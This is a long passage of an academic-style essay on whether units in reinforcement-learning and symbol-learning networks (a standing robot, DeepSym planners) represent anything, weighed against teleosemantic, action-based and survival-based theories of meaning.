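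Something similar may have happened in a control experiment that replaced the Yellow pools with Magenta ones. Magenta shapes on the left are not usually big, so the network should not have learned any link to size. Over 20 runs, the branch responded strongly to an average of 9.91 per cent of magenta shapes on the left, compared with 100 per cent of yellow shapes on the left in ordinary pictures. Tamosiunaite and colleagues take the low average as a sign that the network rejects false rules. But the standard deviation was 29.74 percentage points. If two of the 20 networks learned the false rule completely and the other 18 did not learn it at all, the average and spread would be about this size.

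### How much the designers supplied

The reflex signal comes close to supervision because it shows after every picture whether running was the right response. Tamosiunaite and colleagues call this part of the learning "environmentally supervised" in their supplement, although they present the network as learning only from its environment, without outside supervision. The Yellow and Left pools learn from the same kind of signal, and the researchers don't say what in the agent's world would provide it.

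Each of the first three pools has its own target, unlike the hidden units in reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore can't show whether learning by reward would produce such pools.

The designers also chose the three features, gave each its own pools and decided that the yellow-and-left signal should reach Big. The network had to learn whether the two go together, but it didn't have to work out which features to compare. The researchers call the wiring a shortcut and cite one of their earlier studies, in which groups of neurons and the connections between them formed by themselves through a longer process.

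The image network had already learned from 24,300 pictures, each labelled with one of the 27 combinations of size, shape and colour. The researchers added "left" as a label because its signal was otherwise too weak. They regard the image network as interchangeable with others, and could test this by replacing it with one trained without labels or one not trained at all.

Finally, the model has no sensorimotor loop, because "run" is only a signal and doesn't affect the next picture. The standing robot had a body and a loop, but it lacked this network's mechanism for relating one unit's activity to another's.

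### Why the false alarm matters

The designers gave the network a lot of help, but its concepts can drive its actions even when they don't fit the picture. The standing robot's units were never shown to do this. Current joint readings determined every unit's activity in the robot, so if a unit was active when the body was low, an observer would conclude only that it tracked height less well than its label suggested. In the concept network, the first Big pool can become active because the picture contains a big shape, or because the network has learned that shapes with that colour and position are usually big. In the second case the shape may be small, but the agent still runs as it would from a big one, because its action depends on the pool's activity rather than the shape's size.

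An ordinary detector can also misfire, but this mistake depends on what the agent experienced in training. It mostly disappears when the rule no longer holds, and it usually doesn't occur with magenta. One would expect this kind of mistake from something that uses "big" as a stand-in for size.

The agent may only have learned to run from yellow shapes on the left. A direct connection from the yellow-and-left pool to "run" would produce the same behaviour without recreating any of the activity that big shapes cause. Since running is the agent's only response to big shapes, its behaviour can't show whether it treats yellow shapes on the left as big. To test this, the researchers could train the finished network to produce a "hide" signal for big shapes, using no yellow shapes on the left, and then show it a small yellow shape on the left. If the agent hides on the first test, it is treating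 the shape as big in a more general sense.

An observer could also relabel the last Big pool "big, or yellow and on the left", and under that label the pool would make no mistakes. Whether the network misrepresents the shape's size depends on which label is right, and we can't tell that from the network's behaviour alone.

It would also help if the agent learned from its mistakes. If the first Big pool kept learning by reflex avoidance after the feedback was in place, the rule would weaken the active connections whenever the agent ran from a small shape that never loomed. But the feedback produces activity like that caused by big shapes, so these corrections would probably also weaken the response to real big shapes. Adjusting the yellow-and-left connections instead might work better, but the present network has no way to direct the correction there.

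### Letting a planner use learned symbols

Ozturkcu and colleagues had proposed a different addition, in which newer circuits would take over the policy network's units for planning. Ugur, Oztop and others have since built planning systems, but these take their symbols from networks that learn to predict the effects of actions, not from networks trained by reward.

Ahmetoglu, Seker and colleagues (2020), in *DeepSym*, gave a simulated robot arm four actions. It could poke an object from the front, the side or the top, or stack one object on another. From a depth image $o$ of an object, one part of the network, $f$, produces a short code of on-off units. Another part, $g$, uses only this code and the chosen action $a$ to predict the effect $\hat e$:

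$$\hat e = g\big(f(o),\,a\big)$$

The effect includes how far the object moves and the force on the robot's wrist. The researchers increased the number of units until the predictions stopped improving. For pokes this took two units, which have four possible codes.

| Object | Share with its usual code | Human name for that code |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 99.9% | Rollable in all directions |
| Cube | 99.9% | Pushable |
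| Upright cylinder | 99.9% | Pushable |
| Cylinder on its side | 93.0% | Rollable in one direction |
| Cup | 100% | Pushable and insertable |

People named the codes afterwards, and those names shouldn't be confused with what the codes do for the robot. Cubes and upright cylinders, for example, looked different in the depth images but shared a code because they behave alike when poked. The code for single objects also ignored size, which makes little difference to a poke. After the researchers introduced stacking, where size decides whether an object fits into a cup, a new unit learned to respond to the relative size of the two objects.

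To turn the codes into plans, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict the outcome of stacking and converted its branches into rules with probabilities. A standard planning program then used the rules to build towers of a given height. In 20 random problems, the program found a workable plan for 95 per cent, and the robot carried out 70 per cent successfully. For comparison, the researchers trained a network with continuous units and then grouped its activity by k-means, much as Ozturkcu's team had done with the standing robot. With those groups, the figures were 25 and 15 per cent. This supports the warning that Ugur's group later gave about clustering.

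The researchers still had to add some symbols and actions by hand so that the planner could count objects and track the tower's height. The symbols also describe only what affects the next action. In a sliding-tile puzzle, the learned code mainly recorded the empty square and its neighbours, since a move changes nothing else. The planner brought the empty square to the right place in about 90 per cent of problems, but it did not account for the arrangement of the other tiles, and the goal of the puzzle is to put those tiles in order.

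### What the symbols gain and what they cost

Ahmetoglu, Oztop and Ugur (2024), in *Symbolic Manipulation Planning with Discovered Object and Relational Predicates*, added on-off symbols for relations between pairs of objects. This reduced the average error in predicted effects from 4.79 to 3.21 centimetres. Because the same symbols apply to any pair, a system trained with two to four blocks could plan for a scene with eight, though the researchers give only one example. They also ran the system on a real robot. The symbols represented, for instance, the fact that small blocks resting on a long one move with it.

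Making symbols discrete discards information. In *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data*, Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of the same network, one trained with units pushed toward 0 or 1 and the other with units free to take any value in between. The discrete version predicted effects less accurately, with an average error of 3.34 centimetres compared with 2.01, but its symbols gave more consistent rules and better symbolic plans.

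Symbolic planning alone was still unreliable. If the planner assumed that each action would have its most common result, it solved 62 per cent of one-action problems and 22 per cent of five-action problems. Allowing for less common results raised these figures to 72 and 29 per cent. Searching continuous predictions succeeded more often than either method, but took longer. Dogangun and colleagues therefore combined symbolic planning with continuous search. Their system tries symbolic plans first, checks them against the continuous predictions and searches those predictions directly if no plan passes. It solved about 60 per cent of problems with symbols, in an average of 0.006 seconds each, while continuous search needed 0.932 seconds for the same problems. Overall it succeeded about as often as continuous search, so the symbols helped only by making the easier problems faster to solve.

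The designers of these systems still supplied the actions. Kilic and colleagues let the robot use random movements to discover symbols for its actions as well. Their network first learns to predict force and contact, which separate a push from a pick-and-place, and then position, which separates a left push from a right one. It also assigns a new object to a category by how it responds to a few actions rather than how it looks. With these symbols, the robot repositioned and stacked objects more precisely than with Diffusion Policy, an existing method for learning movements from examples.

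None of this requires symbols that people would choose. In *Sparsity Regularisation for Sample Efficient Learning of Symbolic Planning Operators* (2025), Geiss, Agostini and colleagues penalised the relational version of DeepSym for using active symbols. Each symbol then covered more situations, so the system needed fewer observations to plan equally well. It also learned to mark explicitly that two objects have no effect on each other, by setting every relation between them to zero. But its symbols still matched human ones only to a limited extent. In *What Makes a Good Symbol for Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Planning?* (2026), Pan, Liu and Mao define a good symbol by its usefulness: it exposes the either-or choices, such as whether to make contact with an object, that simplify the rest of the problem. Their symbols made planning more efficient and were also easier for people to interpret,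 so symbols can be both useful and readable, though neither property guarantees the other.

A symbol that a planner relies on has a role inside the machine, whether or not anyone has named it. But that role is specific to how the planner uses the symbol. If a planner used one of the standing robot's units to represent height, the same unit might still serve mainly to straighten the knee in the original controller. The obstacle-avoidance study by Ahmetoglu and colleagues is the closest test with units trained by reward, but it involved no planning.

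Researchers could still test the original proposal by freezing the 32-unit network, letting a planner learn rules from the network's hidden activity, and comparing that planner with one that receives the six joint readings directly. The units could help only by recoding those readings in a more convenient form. A third planner, connected to an untrained network of the same size, would show whether any advantage came from learning to stand.

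## Meaning from what training selected a unit to do

Over 20,000 attempts, training adjusted the standing robot's hidden units for their effect on movement, long before anyone thought of connecting them to a planner. Some philosophers hold that a history like this can give a state its content. On their view, a state means something to a system if it carries information, the system uses it, and the system came to use it because doing so worked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes the general idea that content depends at least partly on function, and that an item's function is usually what it was selected for.

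These theories add function because causes alone can't explain how a thought could be mistaken. Suppose the thought "dog" meant whatever causes it. If a fox at dusk also causes it, the thought would mean "dog or fox", and nobody could mistake a fox for a dog. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), following the philosopher Jerry Fodor, calls this the disjunction problem and argues that any theory of representation has to deal with it. Functions help because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it, as a heart does when it stops pumping blood.

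### How a signal gets its function

Fred Dretske developed the version closest to reinforcement learning in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. Stich illustrates it with a rat that gets food for pressing a bar while a light is on. Some state of the rat's visual system already indicates the light, but at first this state isn't connected to pressing the bar. Conditioning connects them because the state indicates the light. For Dretske, the state then has the function of indicating the light, and so represents it.

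Ruth Millikan's theory puts more weight on whatever responds to the signal, often called its consumer. She also defines a thing's function by its history, not its present dispositions. On her view, a small, fast-moving image on a toad's retina represents a bug, because the reflex it triggers can do its job only if a bug is there. The same kind of image on a male hoverfly's retina represents a passing female, because the hoverfly's response serves a different purpose. In the standing robot, the consumers of a hidden unit's activity are the three output units that turn it into torques.

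Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, counts learning from feedback as a separate source of functions, alongside evolution and an organism's survival. He also requires that the system produce the outcome robustly, from different starting points and despite disturbances. His toy example is a machine that moves along a line to a power source. One register tracks the machine's position, another holds the position of the source, and the difference between them drives the wheels. If the source is at 10 and a fault makes the position register read 3 too high, the machine stops at 7. Shea can explain this failure by saying that the register misrepresents the machine's position.

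This explanation depends on the machine's past. If the same machine had formed by chance a moment ago, nothing would make 10 the right place to stop and 7 the wrong one. Once recharging at 10 has fixed the second register at that value, stopping at 7 counts as a failure.

For a hidden unit and a condition such as falling, these theories suggest a checklist:

- **Information:** Was the unit's activity a sign of falling in the situations where the agent learned?
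- **Use:** Does the activity change what the agent does?
- **Selection:** Did training create or keep this use because the activity was a sign of falling?
- **Error:** Could the unit be active when the body isn't falling, in a way that counts as a mistake?

Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, proposed a similar list of criteria for brains and noted that typical experiments only correlate neural activity with a stimulus or movement. They also required that removing the activity must prevent the behaviour it enables, which seems too strict for networks with backup units. Their later article, *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (2022), has three criteria instead of four.

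The four units whose activity rose as the standing robot began to fall are a good test case, because falling costs the robot reward.

### Information from the wrong situation

Shea's definition of information is undemanding. A unit's activity $F$ carries usable information about a condition $G$ if

$$P(G\mid F) > P(G)$$

throughout some range of situations, and for the same reason throughout. A reliably lower probability would do as well. But to explain what the agent learned, the relation has to hold in the situations where it learned. Ozturkcu and colleagues recorded the four rising units after training, with a weaker push than the robot had ever trained with.

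This doesn't rule the units out. Shea borrows a point from Millikan about honeybees, which dance at an angle that shows other bees which way to fly. Even if no bee has ever danced at exactly 42.5 degrees, such a dance would still have the function of sending bees in that direction, because it belongs to a system that evolution selected as a whole. A new kind of fall could count in the same way if the units had responded to similar falls in training. Training did include falls, since an attempt ended when the head dropped below half a metre, but the published results don't include how often this happened or what these four units did at the time.

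It also matters how good a sign the units are. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, measure this as sensitivity, the share of the uncertainty about a condition $s$ that a response $r$ removes:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)}$$

Suppose the robot is falling in 10 per cent of recorded steps. A unit is highly active in all of these steps, and in another 30 per cent, when the robot is squatting. Its sensitivity is only 0.31, because three quarters of the steps in which it is highly active are squats. If it were highly active only during falls, its sensitivity would be 1. Nobody has published the squat recordings for these four units separately.

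### Unknown effects on the torques

Every hidden unit feeds the three outputs, so the four units almost certainly change the torques a little. The size and direction of the effect are unknown because Ozturkcu and colleagues published neither the output weights nor any test that silenced the units. The rising curves are also ambiguous because the researchers rescaled all activity to between 0 and 1. If the units can take negative values, a rising curve might show a unit going from −0.9 to −0.1, which would mean its effect on the torques was shrinking.

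The recorded fall doesn't show that the units helped, either, since they became more active and the robot fell anyway. They could have detected the fall correctly, but evidence that they're useful has to come from times when the robot started to fall and recovered.

Shea's requirement of robustness is a further difficulty. He contrasts his toy machine with the firing pin of a rifle, which passes on the movement of the trigger without adjusting to anything further away. The standing robot does more than a firing pin because it corrects its posture, but a slightly weaker push made it fall. Shea allows degrees of robustness, and describing a very fragile skill in terms of representation explains little. Experimenters could measure how robust the skill is by starting the robot from different squats and varying the push in both directions.

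### What falls could have taught the network

The training rule shows how falls could have shaped a unit's effect. The torque $u_k$ at joint $k$ differs by chance from the network's output $\mu_k$. If that output is a weighted sum of the hidden activities, the policy gradient changes the connection from unit $j$ to joint $k$ by

$$\Delta v_{kj} = \eta\,A\,\frac{(u_k-\mu_k)\,h_j}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $v_{kj}$ is the connection's weight, $h_j$ is the unit's activity, $\sigma$ is the spread of the random variation, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $A$ is how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted.

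Suppose the body starts to sink halfway through an attempt, and a chance increase in hip torque saves it. The robot then stands for about 50 more steps, each with a reward of about 1.56, so the rescue increases the total reward by up to 78 and $A$ is large. The weight to the hip from a unit with an activity of 0.9 during the sinking grows nine times as much as the weight from a unit with an activity of 0.1. After many such rescues, the units that are active during sinking will drive the hip strongly. Their activity comes to cause a movement because it occurs when that movement is rewarded, which is very close to Dretske's account of the rat.

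In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier, learned to output "panda" because certain internal patterns go with pictures of pandas, yet it isn't pursuing anything. Butlin therefore adds a condition that learning must be sensitive to how present outputs affect later inputs and rewards. The robot's learning rule meets this condition because it credits each torque with all the reward that follows. For example, a torque that tips the body may not reduce the reward at first but may end the attempt ten steps later.

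So falls could have shaped the four units in the right way, but it is less clear that they did. The activity $h_j$ enters the formula at every step, whether or not the body is sinking. The units may therefore have gained their weights while helping the robot out of its squat, and their response to falling may be a by-product. Both histories could produce exactly the same weights, so no test on the finished network can show which one occurred.

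An experimenter would have to repeat the training. They could keep one total of the weight changes from steps when the body is sinking and another of the changes from all other steps. A more direct test would be to replace a unit's activity during every fall with its average, so that the unit carries no information about falling, and check whether the same connections form.

The selection condition also makes it matter less that an untrained unit might track height or falling. The rat's visual state likewise indicated the light before any training. A unit can indicate falling by luck at first and still acquire the function of indicating it, if training then strengthens the unit's effect because it indicates falling. A correlation that never contributed to reward gives a unit no content of this kind, however easy the correlation is to detect. The Ms. Pacman feature for losing the last life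 is an example, since the game ignores the joystick while that feature is active.

### Could the units give a false alarm?

If the four units mean "falling", their signal was correct during the recorded fall. An experimenter could produce a false alarm by feeding the network the velocity readings of a fall while the robot stands still. The network has no memory, so the units would respond as they do in a real fall, and the resulting torques might topple the robot.

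On Shea's view, even a memoryless network can be wrong about the body when its sensors are wrong. Someone could object that its units would still be registering their inputs correctly. But the position register in Shea's toy machine also correlates with the machine's sensors, and that correlation helps to explain how the machine reaches the power source only if we add that the sensors track position. The register's correlation with position explains this more directly. Similarly, the robot's reward depended on whether its body stayed up, whatever its sensors read. The simulated sensors were never wrong, so the published experiment contains no example of this error.

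A different mistake may have occurred before the fall began. The push was weaker than in training, so some pattern over the hidden units may have misrepresented its strength. But nobody has identified such a pattern, and we can explain the fall just as well by saying that the network was tuned to a stronger push. *From Fly Detectors to Action Control* (2022) argues that reinforcement learning research on movement can be given a representational interpretation. Shea also requires that interpretation to explain the behaviour better than a description that doesn't mention representation.

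### "Falling", "low" or "push harder"

Even a unit's complete training history might fit several labels. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, presents this as a dilemma for Dretske. If a state must correlate perfectly with a condition during learning, its content is clear, but the state can't be wrong until the agent moves to a new environment. If a weaker correlation is enough, the state can be wrong during learning, but too many conditions qualify as its content. A state that makes a bird peck might indicate a housefly, a fly, prey or a small dark moving speck, since each correlates with food to some degree. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, had argued that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though he thought it pointed toward a better theory.

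Several labels compete with "falling" for the robot's four units:

| Rival label | Did training separate it from "falling"? |
|---|---|
| The head is low | Yes. In the squat the head is low, but in a successful attempt the body is rising |
| Readings typical of a fall | No. The simulated sensors were always right |
| Push harder at the hip | No. Each unit's activity always produces its own fixed push |

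If the push that stops a fall is harmful in the squat, training would have favored units that respond differently to "low" and "falling". Shea prefers the more direct explanation, which counts against "readings typical of a fall" as the units' meaning.

The interpretation "push harder at the hip" is more difficult to rule out. The toy machine computes a difference between two registers before it moves, so an observer can distinguish states that describe its situation from states that command its wheels. In the standing robot, each hidden unit is one step from the sensor readings and one step from the torques, so it is hard to see why we should say the unit describes the robot's situation rather than commands its joints, or the reverse.

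Perhaps a unit's content does not have to be determinate. The toy machine's second register correlates equally well with "power source" and "place worth reaching", since the two always occur together in the machine's life, and Shea accepts that its content is indeterminate between them. If the four units met the rest of the checklist, their content might be something like "the body is sinking in a way that this push corrects". "Now falling down!" would then be more precise than any distinction the network makes.

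### The designer chose the reward

Ozturkcu and colleagues chose to reward a high head position, so standing up can seem to be the researchers' goal, and any function the units have can seem to belong to the researchers too. Feser (2010) uses Dretske's doorbell example to explain a similar problem. A faulty doorbell that rings by itself still means that someone is at the button, but only because people use doorbells for that purpose. According to Butlin, Dretske argued in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because nothing can be both artificial and a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske's book mentions artificial networks that learn.

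Shea agrees that design alone gives a system only borrowed content. But he thinks learning gives the system functions of its own, regardless of what made the feedback rewarding. A child who claps to make a parent smile has learned a behaviour with that function, even though the parent decides when to smile. People in experiments learn to press keys for points, and we can explain why they press without explaining why they want points.

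Although the designer chooses the reward, training can give units functions that the designer didn't intend. Suppose the researchers had mistyped the reward so that it increased as the head got lower, while each attempt still ended if the head dropped to half a metre. The robot would probably have learned to keep its head just above that height, and the units that kept it there would have had a function that nobody intended. Some other theories of meaning also require the behaviour to be good for the robot, and this example doesn't show that keeping its head low, or standing, is.

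### Weights that no longer change

Buckner holds that a representation is about whatever the system tends to track better over time as it responds to its own prediction errors. The standing robot's weights are fixed after training, so it doesn't get better at tracking anything, even when it falls. On Buckner's view, its network therefore has no content of this kind, though he leaves room for simpler kinds of content that come from evolution or conditioning.

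Butlin takes the opposite view of frozen systems. He argues that an output counts as an action because of the history that produced it, so a system that learned by reward remains an agent after its learning stops. This seems right for content too, since a person who can no longer learn new words still understands the old ones. But the frozen robot has no way to register that it was wrong, so only an observer could recognise a false alarm as a mistake.

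However, relying on history has the odd consequence that two identical networks can differ in whether they are agents. Butlin considers a second network that learns to imitate the first from examples of its behaviour. He denies that the imitator is an agent, because its training was not sensitive to how actions lead to later rewards. Yet the two networks could in principle have identical weights. They would then behave identically, and an experimenter with access only to the finished networks couldn't tell which was the agent.

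### Is the critic a better candidate?

The critic learns about falls more directly than the policy network does. A robot that will stand for another 50 steps has about 78 in reward ahead of it, while one that will hit the half-metre limit within five steps has less than 8. A critic unit that tracked an approaching fall would therefore improve its estimates of future reward even if no torque could prevent the fall. The critic also has a clear standard of error, because a researcher can compare each estimate with the reward that followed. Just before the robot began to sink under the weaker push, the critic's estimate would probably have been too high.

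But the critic's estimates are less clear than they look, because the study's formulas give it the same six readings as the policy network and no clock. A robot standing still has about 94 in reward ahead of it at step 40 and about 8 at step 95, but its readings are the same at both steps. The critic can only learn an average of such cases, so many of its errors would have nothing to do with balance.

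The larger problem is that the agent itself never uses the critic's estimates. During training, the learning program uses them to decide which torques to encourage, so the critic has a consumer, but it is outside the agent. After training, nothing uses them. Training also corrects the critic by comparing its output with a target, much as it corrects an image classifier, so on Butlin's account the critic by itself would have a function but no goals. That function is to estimate future reward, so "things are about to go badly" describes a low estimate better than "the body is falling".

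Some agents use their value estimates to act. In Q-learning, a network estimates the future reward $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and training moves each estimate in the direction of the error

$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $R$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the best action there, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. The agent then chooses the action with the highest estimate. The same numbers are therefore corrected by experience and used to choose what to do. Shibata's group used a related method for the agent that opened two doors, and its two stage-marking units seem to have formed to produce suitable Q-values. If silencing those units changed the agent's choices, they would have a better claim to content than either the standing robot's critic or its four falling units.

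## Meaning from the agent's own needs

Experience can correct an agent that chooses by its Q-values, but the agent loses nothing when it is wrong. The program just records a smaller reward and starts the next attempt. Several philosophers and roboticists think this lack of stakes matters more than how the agent's states came to be useful. They hold that a system must have something to lose before anything can mean something to it, and the strictest version of this view requires that the system's own existence be at stake.

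### Symbols explained only by other symbols

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad introduced the symbol grounding problem. He asked how symbols could have meaning for the machine that uses them, when their meaning seems "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every word is explained by other words the learner doesn't understand.

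Harnad himself proposed connecting symbols to sensors through neural networks. The networks would find the features that objects of one kind share and name each kind, and a separate system would combine the names. Fifteen years later, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Taddeo and Floridi reviewed this and seven other proposals and rejected all eight. Taddeo and Floridi require "zero semantic commitment", which means that an agent may start with sensors, motors and learning procedures, but its designers may not build in or later supply anything that already has meaning. In supervised learning, a person picks the examples and keeps giving feedback, so they count any resulting meaning as borrowed. They also reject networks that learn without supervision, partly because someone has to check whether the categories make sense. This objection is weaker, since an agent could use its categories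 whether or not anyone checked them.

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. The standing robot's own movements produced its training data, and the reward did not specify what any hidden unit should represent. But a reward is also repeated feedback, and someone chose to make it increase with the height of the robot's head.

A reward breaks the condition if it has meaning before the agent has learned anything. In the training program, the reward is only a number that makes some torques more likely, and it would work just as well if the designers forgot what it measured. Similarly, an infant will repeat whatever produced a sweet taste without knowing anything about sugar. If sweetness counts as built-in meaning, animals fail the condition too. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* argues that nothing can meet the condition, including the action-based solution that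 Taddeo and Floridi offered in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007).

Allowing rewards seems more sensible. The standing robot might then meet the condition even though it doesn't need to stand, because the condition concerns where meaning comes from and doesn't require the agent to need anything.

### Finding out that an action failed

Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist, bases representation on action. When a frog is ready to flick its tongue, its readiness presupposes that a flick would end in a meal, which is true if there is a fly in front of it and false if there is a pebble. A frog that flicks and gets nothing has detected the error itself. Bickhard thinks a system must be at least potentially able to detect its errors in order to represent anything, because otherwise it couldn't use them to guide its actions or to learn. His theory differs from one based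 on selection because what the frog's state presupposes depends on what the frog is ready to do now, not on its history.

The standing robot can't detect this kind of error, because its network never predicts what a torque will do and so has nothing to compare the next readings with.

A few extra outputs would be enough for the network to predict an action's result, which the agent could then compare with the actual result. Suppose the network predicts that a torque will open the knee by 2 degrees before the next reading, but the knee opens by only 0.5. The agent can detect the 1.5-degree shortfall and push harder. The curious agent in the simulated tower had a network for such predictions, but it used the prediction errors as rewards for exploring, not as signs that an action had failed.

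Even with such a comparison, the 1.5 degrees is only a surprise, unless the robot needed the knee to open, in which case it is a failure. Bickhard finds such needs in simple organisms. A bacterium changes direction when it senses that it is moving away from sugar, and its survival depends on these changes.

### What an agent learns by moving

Action also affects what an agent can perceive. *Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents* (Pfeifer and Scheier, 1998) argues that a robot can make a hard recognition problem easier by moving. A post looks different to the camera from different distances and angles, so its size is difficult to learn from separate pictures. But a robot that drives around the post turns more sharply if the post is thin, so its turning rate indicates the post's size.

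They also warn against confusing an observer's view with the agent's. They describe small robots that gathered scattered foam cubes into clusters within about 20 minutes. The robots' networks contained only a rule to turn away from anything sensed on one side, and nothing about cubes or clusters. The sensors missed cubes straight ahead, so the robots pushed those cubes along. When the sensors were moved to the front, the same rule made the robots avoid the cubes. Someone examining only the network could not tell whether a unit for "something on the left" served to gather cubes or to avoid them.

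Pak (2023) examines the role of action further in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*. A sensorimotor contingency is a regular relation between an action and its sensory consequences, such as how a sponge gives way when someone squeezes it. Some follow directly from physics, such as the visual scene moving right when the head turns left. Others are habits an agent keeps up over time, such as running so that a ball stays in a certain part of the visual field until it can be caught. Pak cites a classic experiment in which kittens learned to use vision properly only if their own movements controlled what they saw.

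For the standing robot, one such relation is that a certain knee torque straightens the knee. If an experimenter reversed the knee motor, each hidden unit would still respond to the readings as before, but activity that used to straighten the knee would now bend it. On an action-based account, the unit would then misrepresent the knee, even though its correlation with the readings was unchanged. The robot would again be unable to detect the error.

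These relations explain how an agent can perceive through action, but not why one result should matter more to it than another. One of Pfeifer and Scheier's requirements for a "complete agent" is self-sufficiency, the ability to sustain itself for long periods, but they set this aside in their paper.

### More than a closed loop

Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2003 that a closed sensorimotor loop isn't enough to give a robot concerns of its own. A robot that steers toward a light has such a loop but loses nothing if it misses the light. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (2010), he bases meaning on autonomy, which he defines as operational closure. Roughly, a system is closed in this sense if its processes depend on and sustain one another. An animal's gut digests food, for example, and the food supplies the material that keeps the gut working. What an event means to the animal then depends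 on how it affects this organisation.

Di Paolo also considers whether habits could be autonomous in a similar way, since an agent sustains a habit by practising it. He returns to an earlier model in which each of a robot's neurons has a preferred range of activity, and connections change only when activity leaves that range. After an experimenter swaps the left and right light sensors, the robot at first steers away from the light. This pushes neurons out of their ranges, and their connections change until the robot approaches the light again.

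These units come closer than the standing robot's to having something to maintain, because leaving their range has consequences inside the network. But an evolutionary search had linked staying within the ranges to approaching the light. Without that link, the neurons could have settled within their ranges while the robot drove away from the light.

### Information that keeps a system going

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, measure meaning by its effect on survival. They scramble a system's information about its environment, and that information counts as meaningful to the system if the system then lasts less well. A bird that has hidden its winter food may die if it is moved to another forest, so its information about its own forest is meaningful to it. Moving a rock to another field hardly changes how soon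 it crumbles, so the correlations between the rock and its field are not meaningful to the rock.

They call the measure of how well a system lasts its viability, $V$. The value of all the information is

$$\Delta V = V(p) - V(\hat p)$$

where $p$ is the actual situation after some chosen time and $\hat p$ is the situation after the same time if the information was fully scrambled at the start. To find how much of the information is meaningful, they look for the least that the system could keep without any change in viability:

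$$S = \min_{\phi}\ I\big(X;\phi(Y)\big)\quad\text{such that } V \text{ stays the same}$$

Here $X$ is the state of the system, $Y$ is the state of the environment and $I$ is mutual information. The function $\phi$ merges some states of the environment, so that the system can no longer distinguish them.

In their example, food is in one of five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle and knows exactly where the food is, which takes 2.32 bits of information. But the agent can eat anything within one place of itself, so it doesn't need to distinguish the middle three places. Merging them leaves 1.37 bits of meaningful information.

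Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy for viability, because a living thing stays within a tiny fraction of the states that its matter could be in. Expected lifetime is easier to work with. Suppose a battery-powered robot has to find a charger, its "food", which on each trip is at the left or right end of a corridor and is either red or blue, all with equal chances. The robot's one food sensor reports the side correctly on 90 per cent of trips and the colour on all of them. The robot goes to the reported side. A full battery lasts for two trips, so the robot stops for good after missing the charger twice in a row. If it misses with probability $q$, its expected lifetime is

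$$V = \frac{1+q}{q^2}\ \text{trips}$$

An experimenter can scramble the information by replacing the reported side with a random one on some trips:

| Reports of side replaced | Chance of a miss | Information about side | Expected lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.53 bits | 110 trips |
| A quarter | 20% | 0.28 bits | 30 trips |
| Half | 30% | 0.12 bits | 14 trips |
| All | 50% | 0 bits | 6 trips |

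Scrambling the colour does not affect this robot's lifetime, so the full bit of information about colour means nothing to the robot. All 0.53 bits about the side are meaningful.

If someone wires the robot to go to the side opposite the one its sensor indicates, it misses on 90 per cent of trips and lasts only 2.3 trips on average, worse than with no information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that misrepresentation appears in their theory when information has negative value, as it does here. But the sensor is still right nine times out of ten, so the fault seems to be in the wiring.

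Their score for single cases identifies mistakes better. It compares how often a report $x$ and a fact $y$ occur together with how often they would by chance:

$$s(x;y) = \log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

For this robot, a correct report of the side scores 0.85 bits and a wrong one scores −2.32 bits. But the score is the same whether the robot uses the report well or badly, so survival determines which information matters but not which reports are errors.

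### How precise does the information have to be?

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the theory to a simulated forager that moves in a straight line, burning fuel, and turns only when it detects food. The researchers added noise to the direction in which it turned and measured its lifetime in 10,000 runs at each of 200 noise levels. The noise made almost no difference up to a threshold, beyond which lifetimes fell sharply.

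Geometry explains why there is a threshold. A forager that detects food 10 metres away and can collect anything within 1 metre may be off course by up to 5.7 degrees. A direction that precise contains about 5 bits, and more precision won't help the forager eat. The same reasoning limits how exact a label should be. If a unit in this forager tracked the direction of food to a tenth of a degree, most of that detail would be useful only to the observer.

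The result depends on what counts as survival. Sowinski and colleagues and *The Physics of Life* (2025) treat viability as a product of the agent's own dynamics. Kolchinsky and Wolpert more cautiously say that the scientist chooses it, though they hope for an objective way to derive it. The standing robot's joint readings carry a lot of meaningful information if viability means keeping its head above half a metre. If viability means keeping the body in one piece, the readings carry little, because a robot that can fall without damage is much like the rock.

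### Rewards for keeping the body in balance

In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the state of the agent's body. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin introduced the theory in 2011 and extended it in 2014. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review it and its later versions. The agent has internal variables $h_i$, such as energy or temperature, and each has a set point $h_i^*$. Its drive is its distance from these set points, and its reward is the reduction in drive:

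$$d(H_t) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^m\Big)^{1/n}, \qquad r_t = d(H_t) - d(H_{t+1})$$

When $m$ and $n$ are both 2, drive is the ordinary distance from the set points. Suppose a robot's battery is 6 units below its set point and its temperature is 8 units too high. The drive is 10. Charging by 6 units reduces it to 8, for a reward of 2. If the temperature were right, the same charge would give a reward of 6, or −6 if the battery were also already at its set point. The value of a charger therefore depends on the robot's state, whereas the standing robot always got the same reward for the same head height.

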